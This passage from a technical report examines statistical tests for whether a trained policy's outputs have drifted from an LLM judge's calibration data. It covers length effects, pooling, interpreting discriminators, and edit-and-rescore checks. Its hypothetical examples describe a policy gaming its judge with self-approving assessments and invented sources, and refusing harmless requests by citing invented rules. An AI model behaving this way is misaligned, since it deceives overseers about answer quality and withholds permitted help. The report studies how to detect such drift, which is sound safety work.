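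where I, the Chernoff information, is positive whenever the sources differ, and o(n) is a remainder that matters less and less as n grows. The distance therefore approaches 1 however small it is for a single text. They state that reaching a given AUC takes a number of texts proportional to (1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − AUC)). For a distance of 0.1 and an AUC of 0.9, that is about 230 times an unspecified constant.

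Some differences take far fewer texts to detect. If one policy text in ten contains something that never occurs in the other source, a sample of 22 policy texts has a 90% chance of including at least one such text. Related texts add less evidence than independent ones, so more are needed. Chakraborty and colleagues give a second theorem for texts that fall into groups, such as sentences on one topic. The required number of texts then has an extra term that grows with group size and the strength of dependence within groups, and disappears when the texts are independent.

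Their experiments moved in the direction the theory predicts, but some of the gains look too large. On news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs, the estimated AUC of the best possible detector rose from 58% with single words to 97% with six-word sequences. With only 500 passages per dataset, most six-word sequences occur once, so even two halves of one source would appear to differ. In another experiment, giving a simple classifier two texts instead of one raised its AUC from 73% to 97%. Adding two independent, normally distributed scores would raise it to only about 81%. The rest of the gain may come from passages that appeared in both training and test pairs.

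The two theorems are compatible. Sadasivan and colleagues' limit applies to texts of any length, but the distance it depends on grows as the texts get longer or the detector receives several at once. In their survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, which shares several authors with the reply, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) add that the amount of text available from one source depends on the application. A teacher may have only one essay to judge, while a developer checking a policy has thousands of texts and already knows which source each came from, so the low AUC that Sadasivan and colleagues warn about is not an obstacle for the developer. A distance of 0.04 caps the AUC for a single text at 0.54, but a good discriminator can detect that distance with a few thousand test texts.

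### Measured accuracy at different lengths

*Detecting AI-Generated Text*, a survey by Fraser, Dawkins and Kiritchenko (2024), cites experiments in which detecting machine text required roughly 100 to 200 words. It also describes a detector whose accuracy rose from 80% to nearly 100% when it received ten tweets from an account joined together. The effect of length depended on how the model picked its tokens. Cutting texts from 256 words to 64 lowered accuracy by ten points for nucleus sampling, which picks from a set of likely tokens that widens when the model is uncertain, but by less than one point for sampling from a fixed number of top candidates.

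Newer detectors depend less on text length than older ones, but length still matters. *READER* (2026) reports over 90% accuracy for its detector on passages shorter than 150 tokens and nearly 100% on longer ones, while most older methods it tested were much weaker on short passages. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detectors in *SnapJudge* (2026) caught more than 80% of machine-written proofs and 88% of prose under 100 words. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), the machine-written texts that a classifier missed averaged 177 words, compared with 243 for those it caught.

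Janga and Zhan measured how three detectors that need no training improved as texts grew from 10 to 200 tokens. They set a separate threshold for each length so that about 5% of human texts raised a false alarm. The best detector, Binoculars, caught 10.5% of machine texts at 10 tokens, 29.3% at 100 and 59.1% at 200. For a detector based on average log-likelihood, the gap between human and machine scores widened with length, from 0.13 to 0.46. Their formula assumes a constant gap, so extrapolating from short texts would have greatly underestimated this detector's performance on longer ones.

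Using more tokens can also make detection worse. *When Less is More* (2026) found that keeping only 40% of a text's tokens could improve detection by more than 15%. Tokens to which a weak scoring model assigned a probability near 1 sometimes misled the detector, and the benefit of discarding them outweighed the loss of length. The detectors in that experiment used a fixed formula. A trained discriminator can learn to give misleading tokens less weight if it has enough examples.

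The closest evidence on comparing language models with each other comes from a truncation experiment by Sun and colleagues. They kept only the first part of each response, up to a fixed number of tokens, and trained classifiers to identify which model wrote it. Accuracy rose with input length for chat, instruct and base models, and began to level off beyond 256 tokens. For the chat and instruct models, it was about 50% at one token.

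The first words of a response help a lot in identifying these models, whereas the marker phrase is equally likely to appear anywhere. The classifiers were also close to their maximum accuracy on complete responses, so later tokens could add little. Two checkpoints of one policy may open their answers the same way and differ only in habits spread through the text. Accuracy could then keep rising well beyond 256 tokens. There is little direct evidence on this, because Gao and colleagues limited answers to 50 tokens in their tests on fine-tuned checkpoints.

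### Why practice can fall short

Many encoders accept only a limited number of tokens. RoBERTa's limit is 512, and the usual software settings discard whatever comes later. This is a serious gap for a judge, because if a policy appended a self-approving assessment to a 2,000-token answer, a discriminator limited to the first 512 tokens would never receive it. Fraser and colleagues describe a broad comparison in which the best detector used Longformer, an encoder with a longer limit, but that detector was trained on more than 300,000 texts.

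An encoder that accepts the whole text can still lose a local change. Many encoders average a text's token vectors into one embedding (average pooling). Suppose the policy adds a 50-token passage to each answer, and some feature is one standard deviation higher in those tokens than elsewhere. If tokens are independent, the average over an answer of n tokens moves by 50/n standard deviations, while its random variation is 1/√n. The ratio of change to noise is therefore 50/√n, which falls as the text gets longer. The best accuracy from this average is 96% at 200 tokens, 71% at 2,000 and 60% at 10,000. This is the reverse of the pattern for the marker phrase. Fine-tuning can reduce the problem by training the encoder to amplify the tokens that matter.

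Labelled long documents are also scarce, because people must read them. A labelling budget of 400,000 tokens covers 2,000 answers of 200 tokens each, but only 40 answers of 10,000 tokens. With 40 documents from each source, split equally between training and testing, the discriminator has 40 training documents. Suppose it can choose from 10,000 irrelevant phrases, each of which appears in half the documents regardless of source. By luck, the best of them will probably classify about 32 of the 40 correctly. A phrase with a true accuracy of 72% would get only about 29 right, so the discriminator would select the irrelevant phrase and do no better than chance on the test documents. Training on newly generated documents avoids this problem, if the early checkpoint still exists.

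### Truncation, chunks and pooling

Truncation, which keeps only the first part of each text, is the simplest way to handle long text. It is fast and works well when a policy has changed how it begins its answers. A better variant keeps both the beginning and the end.

Another approach is to cut each document into chunks of, say, 256 tokens, train the discriminator to identify the source of each chunk, and combine the chunk scores into one score per document. Averaging the logits accumulates evidence from the whole document, as in the marker example. Maximum pooling takes the highest logit instead, so one unusual chunk can determine the document's score.

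A search in October 2026 found no published comparison of these methods for two-sample testing, but a simple model shows how they differ. In this model, each document has eight chunks whose scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The policy's change raises either every chunk's score by 0.5 or only the last chunk's score by 3. The accuracies below use the best cut-off in each case.

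| Score for the document | Small change in every chunk | Large change in the last chunk |
|---|---|---|
| First chunk only | 60% | 50% |
| Average over chunks | 76% | 70% |
| Highest chunk | 66% | 85% |

Averaging is the better default because it works reasonably well in both cases. A developer worried about a specific local trick could test both the average and the maximum, and split the significance level between them.

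Maximum pooling tends to give longer documents higher scores. If 5% of ordinary chunks score above some cut-off, a document with eight chunks has a 34% chance of containing at least one such chunk, and a document with forty has an 87% chance. The discriminator would then assign long documents to the policy sample even if their content had not changed.

The discriminator should train on pieces about as long as those it will score. Fraser and colleagues report that detectors trained only on full essays performed at chance on single sentences, and that adding sentences to the training data raised accuracy to 93%. However, training on chunks makes a local change harder to learn. If only one chunk in eight contains a self-approving assessment, the other seven are still labeled "policy sample" but show no sign of it.

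Chunks from one document are not independent tests, and neither are several responses to one prompt. A hundred test documents with eight chunks each yield 800 guesses, but if guesses from the same document have a correlation of 0.2, the 800 are equivalent to only about 333 independent guesses. The train-test split, any permutation and the test itself should therefore use the document as the unit, with one combined score per document.

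### Length as a cue

A classifier can identify a text's source from its length alone. Fraser and colleagues describe detectors that learned to treat long texts as machine-written because ChatGPT's answers were longer than people's answers to the same prompts. The detectors then flagged long texts written by people. In the running example, a classifier that uses only length is 80% accurate.

This difference in length matters for a judge, since the example judge agrees with people less often on long answers, but it can hide other differences. A developer should report the discriminator's accuracy on complete texts, its accuracy on texts matched on length, and the accuracy of a discriminator given only the length. If these are 80%, 50% and 80%, the discriminator is detecting only that the policy writes longer answers. If the accuracy on matched texts is 65% instead, the answers also differ in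 other ways.

Answers matched on length should still be matched on prompt. The early checkpoint may have written long answers only to difficult questions, while the later one writes them to all questions. Comparing all long answers would then compare answers to difficult questions with answers to ordinary ones. The developer can instead keep only prompts where both answers are short or both are long. If the two lengths are unrelated, this keeps 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 34% of prompts, or 340 of the 1,000 in the test part. The lowest true accuracy that the test detects with 80% power then rises from about 52.8% to 54.8%.

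Two length categories may be too coarse. Janga and Zhan tried a single threshold for all texts from 10 to 100 tokens, aiming for 5% false alarms. For Binoculars, the false-alarm rate was 10.6% at 10 tokens and 1.4% at 100, because its scores vary more on short texts. A two-sample discriminator can use such differences to infer length, so narrower length bands are safer if enough texts remain in each.

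The developer can also cut every answer to the same number of tokens, but must first drop answers shorter than the cut, because the classifier could still use their length. Asking the models for short answers changes the text being compared. When Sun and colleagues told four instruct models to answer in one paragraph of at most 100 words, classifier accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 93.0%. Length was therefore not the main cue for telling those models apart, although the instruction may also have changed their style.

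### The size of the difference

On long text, the test will reject exact equality almost every time. Suppose the later checkpoint uses the marker phrase 5% more often than the early one, 1.05 times per 1,000 tokens instead of once. A test based on the count would need about 300,000 held-out texts for 80% power if each text had 100 tokens, but only about 1,600 if each had 10,000. Few developers would stop training over so small a change, but the p-value doesn't measure its size.

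Accuracy is a better guide to the size of a change, but it also depends on text length. When the later checkpoint uses the phrase twice as often, accuracy is 54% on short texts and 91% on very long ones, although the policy has changed by the same amount. Accuracy near 100% on long documents could come from a large change in behaviour or from many trivial ones. The corresponding distance is then close to 1, which puts almost no limit on how far the judge's agreement with people might have fallen.

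Accuracies are comparable between checkpoints only when the texts have the same length. A developer can measure accuracy on excerpts of a fixed length, such as 256 tokens, throughout training, as well as on complete texts. For changes spread evenly through the text, the mean logit difference divided by the number of tokens can also be compared across lengths. With an ideal discriminator, the marker example gives a difference of 0.07 at 100 tokens and 6.9 at 10,000, or about 0.0007 per token in both cases.

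Dividing by length would understate a local change, such as one self-approving assessment per answer, because it would count for less in a longer answer. The share of answers affected is a better measure of such changes. An alarm level should be set on one of these measures at a stated length, since a fixed p-value would set off the alarm for smaller and smaller changes as the policy's answers grew longer.

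## Finding out which features the discriminator uses

A discriminator that still beats chance on texts of equal length is using some difference other than length, but its accuracy doesn't show which one. The policy may have started adding headings, stopped using a stock phrase or learned to approve of its own answers, and a developer would respond differently to each. The steps below, ordered roughly by effort, can narrow down the cause. The developer should first set some texts aside for testing, because a feature usually looks stronger in the texts where it was found than in new ones. If both checkpoints still exist, the developer can instead generate new answers to unused prompts.

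### Reading the extreme texts

The developer sorts the held-out texts by the discriminator's probability that each came from the policy, and reads those at both ends. This finds a rare change faster than reading at random. If 5% of the policy's answers contain a self-approving assessment, a random sample of 20 policy texts has a 36% chance of containing none. If the discriminator has learned to recognise the assessments, the 20 policy texts with the highest probabilities will probably all contain one. With matched prompts, it also helps to read the two answers to a prompt side by side with the sources hidden and guess which is the policy's before checking, because a reader who already knows the source can find a reason for almost any classification.

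It also helps to read the texts that the discriminator confidently misclassifies. If it assigns a calibration text to the policy sample, the early checkpoint may have occasionally behaved in the new way already, and people would then have labelled an example of that behaviour. Policy texts that it assigns to the calibration sample suggest where the policy has not changed. If most of them are answers to coding questions, the change probably affects other kinds of prompts.

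Reading the text is a poor way to find small changes in how often common words appear. Sun and colleagues found that Claude used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than four other chat models, a difference that few readers would notice but a classifier can use.

### Nested discriminators

To measure how much each kind of information contributes, the developer can train a series of discriminators, each using the previous one's inputs plus a new kind. The table shows invented results for three possible later checkpoints, with 2,000 test texts each.

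| Information available | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B | Checkpoint C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 80% | 52% | 51% |
| Length and formatting | 81% | 68% | 51% |
| Length, formatting and words | 81% | 70% | 53% |
| Full text | 82% | 71% | 66% |

Checkpoint A mostly writes longer answers, and checkpoint B mostly formats them differently. Checkpoint C uses nearly the same words at nearly the same rates as the early checkpoint, but combines them differently or uses them in answer to different prompts. Feature counts would not explain that change, so the developer would have to read the outputs and use the descriptions discussed below.

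The gains depend on the order in which the developer adds the features. Long answers tend to have more headings, so length and formatting overlap. Suppose length alone gives 80% accuracy, formatting alone 76% and both together 81%. Formatting then adds one point if it comes after length, but 26 points over chance (50%) if it comes first. Reporting each group's standalone accuracy next to its gain shows this overlap.

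Accuracy can also stay the same when new features add information. For example, an assessment that appears in 5% of policy answers doesn't improve accuracy if the discriminator already classifies those answers correctly because they are long. Log loss is more sensitive. It is the average of −log₂ p over the held-out texts, where p is the probability that the discriminator gave to the true source. A discriminator that always guesses one half has a log loss of 1 bit per text. With equal sample sizes, 1 minus the expected log loss is a lower bound on the bits of information that the features carry about the source. If the discriminators are well trained, the drop in log loss at each step estimates the information that the new features add to the earlier ones.

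All the discriminators classify the same test texts, so the developer should compare their results text by text. Suppose the larger of two discriminators is right on 150 texts that the smaller gets wrong, and wrong on 110 that the smaller gets right. The larger one gains 40 texts, or two percentage points, with a standard error of √260 ≈ 16 texts, so the gain is about 2.5 standard errors above zero. If the developer treated the two accuracies as independent, the gain would be only about 1.6 standard errors above zero.

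Each discriminator must retain the information in the earlier inputs. An encoder that stops at 512 tokens cannot distinguish a 600-token answer from a 2,000-token one, so it may be less accurate than a discriminator that uses only length. One remedy is to combine the encoder's logit with the earlier counts in a final logistic regression, fitted on training texts held out from the encoder.

### Removing one kind of information

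The developer can also start from the full text and remove one kind of information at a time. Sun and colleagues did this for three groups of models, training a new classifier on each altered version of the text. For some versions, they removed punctuation, formatting marks and extra spaces, then shuffled the text. For others, they used another language model to paraphrase the responses, translate them into Chinese or summarise them in one paragraph. The table gives the percentage of responses that each classifier assigned to the right model.

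| Text given to the classifier | Five chat models | Four instruct models | Four base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 20 | 25 | 25 |
| Original | 97.1 | 96.3 | 87.3 |
| Without special characters | 95.1 | 93.8 | 75.4 |
| Words shuffled | 88.9 | 88.9 | 68.3 |
| Letters shuffled | 39.1 | 38.6 | 38.9 |
| Formatting marks only | 73.1 | 77.7 | 38.5 |
| Paraphrased | 91.4 | 92.2 | 71.7 |
| Translated | 91.8 | 92.7 | 74.0 |
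| Summarised | 58.1 | 57.5 | 44.7 |

For the chat models, shuffling the words lowered accuracy by about six points beyond the loss from stripping special characters, so word choice alone is enough to identify most responses. Yet accuracy also stayed above 91% after paraphrasing, which changes the words. Word choice and the information that survives paraphrasing are therefore largely redundant. Removing a feature measures only what the remaining features cannot replace, so the original discriminator may have used a feature even if removing it lowers accuracy only slightly.

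Sun and colleagues conclude from the paraphrases and translations that meaning matters more than exact wording. This goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because a paraphrase usually keeps the order of the points and roughly the same length. A one-paragraph summary removes much more of this structure, and accuracy on summaries was far lower, though still well above chance.

Removing special characters from the base models' text lowered classification accuracy by 12 points, although formatting marks alone were of little use for identifying those models. Punctuation and spacing probably explain much of the drop, and two checkpoints could also differ in them.

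Retraining on altered texts, as Sun and colleagues did, measures the information left in those texts. Running the original discriminator on the altered texts without retraining tests more directly what it relies on, but its accuracy may fall only because shuffled text is unlike anything it trained on.

Once reading has suggested a cause, the developer can test it by removing only that feature from the text. For self-approving assessments at the end of answers, a script could delete the last paragraph of every answer in both samples. If accuracy after retraining falls from 59% to 51%, most of the detectable difference between the samples was in the last paragraph. As a control, the developer can delete the first paragraph instead, to check whether removing any paragraph would have had the same effect.

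### Inspecting the weights

In Sun and colleagues' logistic regression, the phrases with the largest weights included "certainly", "such as" and "overall" for ChatGPT, and "according to" and "based on" for Claude. But each weight measures what a feature adds given all the others, and text features are often strongly correlated.

Suppose the words "worth" and "noting" only ever occur together. Then only the sum of their weights affects the prediction, so weights of 0.8 and 0 fit as well as 0.4 and 0.4, or 2.0 and −1.2. Training usually includes a penalty on large weights. A penalty on their squares is smallest for the equal split, which moves both words down the ranking. A penalty on their absolute values is the same for the first two pairs, so which one the software returns may be arbitrary.

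A weight can even have a misleading sign. Measure length and number of headings in standard deviations, and suppose that the later checkpoint's averages are higher by 1.0 for length and by 0.7 for headings. Suppose also that the two features have a correlation of 0.8 within each source, and that both are normally distributed with the same spread in the two sources. The best weights are then

w(length) = (1.0 − 0.8 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.8²) ≈ 1.2

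w(headings) = (0.7 − 0.8 × 1.0) / (1 − 0.8²) ≈ −0.3.

The later checkpoint uses more headings, but the discriminator gives headings a negative weight because, among answers of equal length, those with more headings are more likely to come from the early checkpoint. A developer who took the negative weight to mean that the policy now uses fewer headings would be wrong.

The simplest safeguard is to list each feature's frequency in each source beside its weight. The developer can also refit the model on random resamples of the prompts and keep only the features that rank highly in most of the refits. It is best to assess correlated features as a group by removing all of them and measuring how far accuracy falls.

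### Describing the difference in words

Language models can propose descriptions of how two collections of text differ and then check them on many texts. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) built an early system of this kind in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa as a discriminator between the two collections and used the texts it classified most confidently as examples. GPT-3 received five texts from each collection and completed a sentence beginning "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". Repeating this with different examples gave 60 candidate descriptions. For each description, a second model, the verifier, picked the text that fitted it better in each of 400 random pairs. The system returned the five descriptions that best separated the collections.

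They tested the system on 54 classification datasets for which people had already described the positive class. A 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 without fine-tuning or a verifier produced a description close to a human one for 7% of the datasets. Adding both raised this to 61%, and using the 175-billion-parameter version raised it to 76%. The system also found artefacts of how the data had been collected. Researchers had been using one dataset to test for subjective language, but the system described it as a contrast between film reviews and plot summaries, which is how its creators had built it.

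A description that fits the texts used to find it may not fit others. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, therefore divided each collection into an exploration half, for finding descriptions, and a validation half, for checking them. They define the validity of a description h as

V(h) = average of T(h, x) over collection A − average of T(h, x) over collection B,

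where T(h, x) is people's certainty, from 0 to 1, that h is true of text x. A language model estimates T first and discards weak candidates. On 300 synthetic problems with known answers, this filter raised the accuracy of descriptions from GPT-4 from 8% to 27%. The system also accepts a statement of what the user wants to know. A developer could ask for differences that might affect a judge's score, which should reduce the number of irrelevant descriptions.

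The filter was less reliable than human raters. The model's estimate of V was higher than the human estimate for all five findings the paper presents in detail. For airline reviews that mention a lack of legroom, for example, the model's estimate was 0.38 and the human estimate was 0.16. Part of the gap may come from selection, since the model's estimates used the same half of the data that the descriptions came from. Across the findings that people checked, the two estimates had a rank correlation of 71%, which is high enough to use the model's estimates to sort candidates but not to decide which ones to accept.

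### Testing many descriptions

Testing many descriptions produces false discoveries. If all 40 descriptions are untrue and the tests are independent, two will pass at a 5% significance level on average, and the chance that at least one passes is 87%. The developer can test each at 0.05/40 = 0.00125, which keeps the chance of any false discovery below 5%. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false discoveries among the descriptions kept. With m descriptions and a target share q, the developer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m, and keeps the first k. With 40 descriptions and a target of 10%, the tenth smallest p-value must be at most 0.025 for ten descriptions to pass.

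Zhong and colleagues' system produced 3,296 descriptions. They chose 21 by hand, partly because these seemed likely to be significant. They applied this procedure to those 21, which they had checked with human raters, and kept 13. The 10% limit applies only to the 21. They also note that the system produces the same description in different words, so it makes sense to merge duplicates before testing.

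When the prompts are matched, a language model receives both answers to a fresh prompt in random order, without their sources, and picks the one that fits the description better, or neither. Suppose it picks one for 100 of 1,000 prompts, and 70 of those picks are the later checkpoint's answer. If the description fitted both checkpoints equally well, each pick would be a coin toss, and the probability of 70 or more would be about 0.00004. The description would pass even the stricter correction for 40 tests.

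### Sparse autoencoders and simpler methods

Asking a language model to compare thousands of answers is expensive, and it may miss some differences. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026, first released in December 2025), Jiang, Sun and colleagues propose checking for tens of thousands of features at once. A sparse autoencoder is a network that converts a language model's hidden state into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, from which it can approximately reconstruct the original. Each number tends to be active (nonzero) for one recognisable concept, such as mentions of dogs. Another language model labels each number by reading ten phrases that activate it and ten that do not.

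Jiang and colleagues passed each text through one reader model, Llama 3.3 70B, and recorded which of 65,536 features were active on at least one token. They then subtracted each feature's frequency in one collection from its frequency in the other. A language model relabelled the 200 features with the largest differences and summarised them in at most ten descriptions. A judge model then checked these descriptions against every response. The texts can come from any model, because the method uses only the reader's hidden states.

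In comparisons between chat models, this method found larger differences than two methods that used only a language model and cost two to eight times as much. It found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions 20 percentage points more often than nine other models. Another test was closer to a comparison of two checkpoints, because it compared LLaVA-Next with Vicuna-7B, the model from which LLaVA-Next's language component was fine-tuned. Stray words such as "nobody" appeared in 8.6 percentage points more of LLaVA-Next's responses.

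The method counts a feature as present if it is active on even one token. This favours long answers, as maximum pooling does, so the developer should match the samples on length first. The software accepted at most 2,048 tokens per text. About 4,000 features had no label, possibly because the company that trained the autoencoder had removed many features related to harmful content. A developer might particularly want to track those features.

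In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared an adapted version of this method with an improved language-model method. For the language-model method, Gemini 2.5 Flash listed the differences between two models' answers to each of 1,000 prompts. The researchers grouped similar differences by their embeddings, and Gemini wrote one description of each group. They then tested the descriptions from both methods on 500 new prompts. They measured frequency, which is the share of prompts for which a description applies, and accuracy, which is how often it points to the right model when it applies.

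These measures distinguish cases that would look the same on a single score. A description that applies to 10% of prompts and is always right has the same difference in frequency, 0.10, as one that applies to every prompt and is right 55% of the time. With 500 prompts, the first would be right on all 50 prompts it applies to, and the probability of this happening by chance is below 1 in 10¹⁴. The second would be right on 275 of the 500, with a p-value of about 0.014, which would not be significant after correcting for 40 tests.

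The two methods had similar frequency and accuracy, but the language-model method gave more general descriptions. When Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language-model method found that the newer version used tables to organise information, while the autoencoder method found more "|" and "-" characters. A direct count confirmed that the share of responses with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. The other comparisons used models fine-tuned to have a known behaviour. For a model trained on risky financial advice, both methods detected the harmful advice, although it appeared for only 3.4% of prompts. Only the language-model method detected the drop in average response length, from 496 to 68 tokens. Neither method detected that another model had learned to assume its user was female, because the assumption almost never appeared in its answers to those prompts.

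A developer can therefore reasonably start with the language-model method, which needs no special equipment, and add the autoencoder when cost or fine detail matters. One weakness of the comparison is that Gemini 2.5 Flash both proposed and checked the descriptions, so a difference it tends to misjudge could pass both stages. A person should check any description that the developer intends to act on.

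Access to a model's internals might reveal tendencies that its answers do not. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explores one way to find them, by turning the difference between two models' hidden states on the same input into words. Finding such tendencies is less urgent for checking a judge that receives only the answers, because a tendency that never affects an answer cannot affect the answer's score.

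### Editing a feature and rescoring

A feature that separates the samples may have no effect on the judge. If the later checkpoint writes "however" where the early one wrote "but", a discriminator can easily tell their outputs apart, but the judge may score both the same. To find out, the developer changes only that feature and measures how much the judge's score changes.

Comparing the average scores of answers with and without the feature would not answer the question. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, give the example of negative responses that also contain more typing errors. A judge that ignored sentiment but penalised errors would seem to prefer positive responses. The quantity they want to measure is the average treatment effect,

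ATE = average of [R(x, y with the feature) − R(x, y without it)],

where R is the judge's score and everything else about the response y stays the same.

A script can edit some features exactly, for example by deleting bold markers. Others require a language model to rewrite the text, and it will usually change more than it should, perhaps by correcting errors. Reber and colleagues address this by rewriting twice. The model removes the feature from a response that has it, then adds it back, and the developer compares the two rewritten versions.

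Suppose a careless answer that includes a favorable assessment of itself scores 7.0. A rewrite without the assessment scores 6.8, and a second rewrite that restores it scores 7.5. The original and the first rewrite differ by 0.2 because the rewriter's corrections added 0.5 while removing the assessment subtracted 0.7. Both rewrites include the corrections, so the 0.7 difference between them is the effect of the assessment. Comparing the two rewrites isolates a feature's effect on average if the rewriter's unwanted changes do not depend on whether it is adding or removing the feature, and if their effect on the score adds to the feature's own.

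Removing a feature from answers that have it may change scores by a different amount than adding it to answers that don't. Removal is more useful for estimating how much the feature has already raised the policy's scores. If 20% of the later checkpoint's answers contain an assessment, none of the early checkpoint's do, and removing it lowers an answer's score by 0.7 points on average, then assessments account for about 0.14 points of any rise in the average score.

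An unedited control is also necessary, as Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) show in *Judge Reliability Harness*. They built software that edits texts without changing their quality and checks whether a judge still gives the expected score. They tested four judge models on student essays (Persuade), harmful content (HarmBench) and requests that could threaten public safety (FORTRESS). The formatting edits changed only blank lines, spaces and indentation. The table gives the percentage of scores that matched the expected one, averaged over the four judges. The formatting column also averages over the three kinds of edit.

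| Benchmark | Formatting edits | Paraphrases | Unedited duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 42.5 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| HarmBench | 55.6 | 71.7 | 68.2 |
| FORTRESS | 78.3 | 57.5 | 83.3 |

Dev and colleagues conclude that formatting changes lower reliability more than changes in wording. Their results on Persuade and HarmBench fit this conclusion, but those on FORTRESS show the reverse, and each test used only about ten texts. On Persuade, the judges did worse on unedited duplicates than on either kind of edited text, so the edits cannot be the main cause of the low scores there. The results are still a good reason not to assume that a shift is harmless if it affects only formatting. A developer should also score each unedited text several times, and count an edit as having an effect only if the change is larger than the variation between those repeated scores.

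People may respond to a feature in the same way a judge does, so the judge's response is not necessarily a fault. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used the double-rewrite method to create pairs of responses that differed in one feature, then compared reward models' preferences with people's. The gap was largest for vague language and jargon, at more than 50%, and was only about 15% for structured layouts such as lists.

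The developer can also start from the judge. *RewardExplainer* (2026) proposes reasons for a reward model's preferences, tests them with edits, and discards those that fail. From 50 pairs of responses, it identified six features that a policy might exploit, including redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. The developer could then measure whether each feature has become more common in the policy's answers, even if the discriminator does not rely on that feature.

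A feature may still matter even if editing it leaves the judge's score unchanged. Suppose a policy starts refusing harmless requests by citing an invented rule, and the judge gives the same score whether or not the rule is real. Edit-and-rescore would show no effect, although people would rate the response with the invented rule lower. An unchanged score is reassuring only if people would also rate both versions the same, which the developer can learn only from human labels.

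## Deciding whether the shift damages the judge

Editing one feature of a text and rescoring it shows how the judge responds to that feature. The developer also needs to know whether the shift as a whole has made the judge less reliable. The discriminator's accuracy doesn't show this, because it measures only how different the policy outputs are from the calibration text.

### Separability and judge error

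Suppose the later checkpoint begins 98% of its answers with "Great question!" and the early checkpoint never did. A discriminator that looks only for this opening correctly classifies 98% of the policy sample and all of the calibration text, so its accuracy is 99%. If the answers are otherwise the same and the judge and the raters ignore the opening, the judge still agrees with the raters on 87% of texts.

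Now suppose the later checkpoint has no stock opening but cites an invented source in 2% of its answers, which the early checkpoint never did. People reject all of these answers and the judge accepts them all. The total variation distance (TV) is only 0.02, so no discriminator can have an expected accuracy above 51%. With 2,000 test texts, an accuracy test would detect this change less than a quarter of the time. Agreement between the judge and people falls from 87% to 0.98 × 0.87 ≈ 85.3%. The drop is small, but training rewards the answers that the judge wrongly accepts, so their share is likely to grow.

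### How far agreement can fall

As before, let a(t) be the probability that the judge and a human rater agree on text t, P the distribution of the calibration text and Q that of the current policy's outputs. The change in average agreement is

A(Q) − A(P) = Σ [Q(t) − P(t)] a(t).

P and Q each sum to 1, so the differences Q(t) − P(t) sum to zero. The positive ones add up to TV and the negative ones to −TV. The right-hand side is largest if a(t) is 1 wherever Q is larger and 0 everywhere else, and it then equals TV. The opposite arrangement gives −TV. Therefore

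|A(Q) − A(P)| ≤ TV.

The bound is tighter if agreement varies less from text to text. Subtracting a constant from every a(t) leaves the sum unchanged, so if a(t) always lies between a_min and a_max, agreement can change by at most (a_max − a_min) × TV. In the running example, agreement is 90% on short answers and 60% on long ones, and the TV between the two length distributions is 0.6. The bound is therefore 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, which equals the fall from 87% to 69%.

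Both bounds assume that a(t) is fixed, so they fail if the judge or the raters change.

A discriminator's accuracy gives only a lower limit on TV, so a test that finds nothing certifies nothing about the judge.

The exception is the rule that compares an answer's exact probabilities under the two checkpoints, because no classifier can be more accurate. If it classifies 1,000 of 2,000 texts correctly, a 95% upper limit on its accuracy is 51.8%, so the total variation distance (TV) is at most about 0.037 and agreement has changed by at most 3.7 points. But even small policy changes push TV towards 1 on long answers, so this rule can reassure a developer only when the policy has barely changed.

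### Testing the judge on new labels

New human labels measure the judge directly. Suppose raters label a random 200 of the later checkpoint's answers and the judge agrees with them on 150, or 75%, compared with 87% on the original 2,000. The 12-point drop is nearly four times its standard error of about 3.1 points. With 200 new labels, a test at the 5% level would detect a smaller drop, to 84%, only about a third of the time.

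Landesberg and Narayan propose a related test for judges that give numerical scores. The developer uses labelled answers from one policy to learn what human score to expect for each judge score, optionally taking the answer's length into account. Raters then score a small sample of answers from a new policy, and the developer subtracts the expected score from each human score. If these differences, called residuals, average zero, the old calibration still gives the right average score for the new policy. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per policy.

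They tried this on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models, with five policies answering every prompt. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and GPT-5 scores from 0 to 1 stood in for human labels. They learned the expected scores on the base policy, Llama 3.3 70B, and tested them on the other four.

The third column of the table shows the percentage of the base policy's answers that were typical of each new policy. An answer counts as typical if its per-token surprisal under the new policy is no higher than the 90th percentile for the new policy's own answers. The percentage should therefore be 90% if the two policies are identical.

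| New policy | Difference from the base policy | Base answers typical of the new policy | Mean-residual test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | Random seed only | 79.6% | Passed |
| Modified prompt | Different system prompt | 49.4% | Passed |
| Unhelpful | Deliberately poor, confusing answers | 25.6% | Failed, at −0.31 |
| Premium | Larger model, Llama 3.1 405B | 19.0% | Passed |

The judge overrated the unhelpful policy by 0.31 on average, almost a third of the scale. The third column also gives a bound on separability, because 90% minus each figure is a lower bound on TV. If the figures are taken at face value, a good enough discriminator could reach at least 86% accuracy on the premium policy and 82% on the unhelpful one, yet the judge's calibration held only for the premium policy. The clone's 79.6% shows that the column's figures can be wrong by about ten points, so the order of the two policies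 is uncertain, but both were clearly far from the base.

None of these policies had been trained against the judge, and the one that failed was deliberately bad. The experiment therefore shows that the test can detect a large failure, but not how often training causes one. The test also checks only the average, so overrated answers can cancel out underrated ones. Landesberg and Narayan suggest dividing the answers into ten groups by score and checking the residuals in each.

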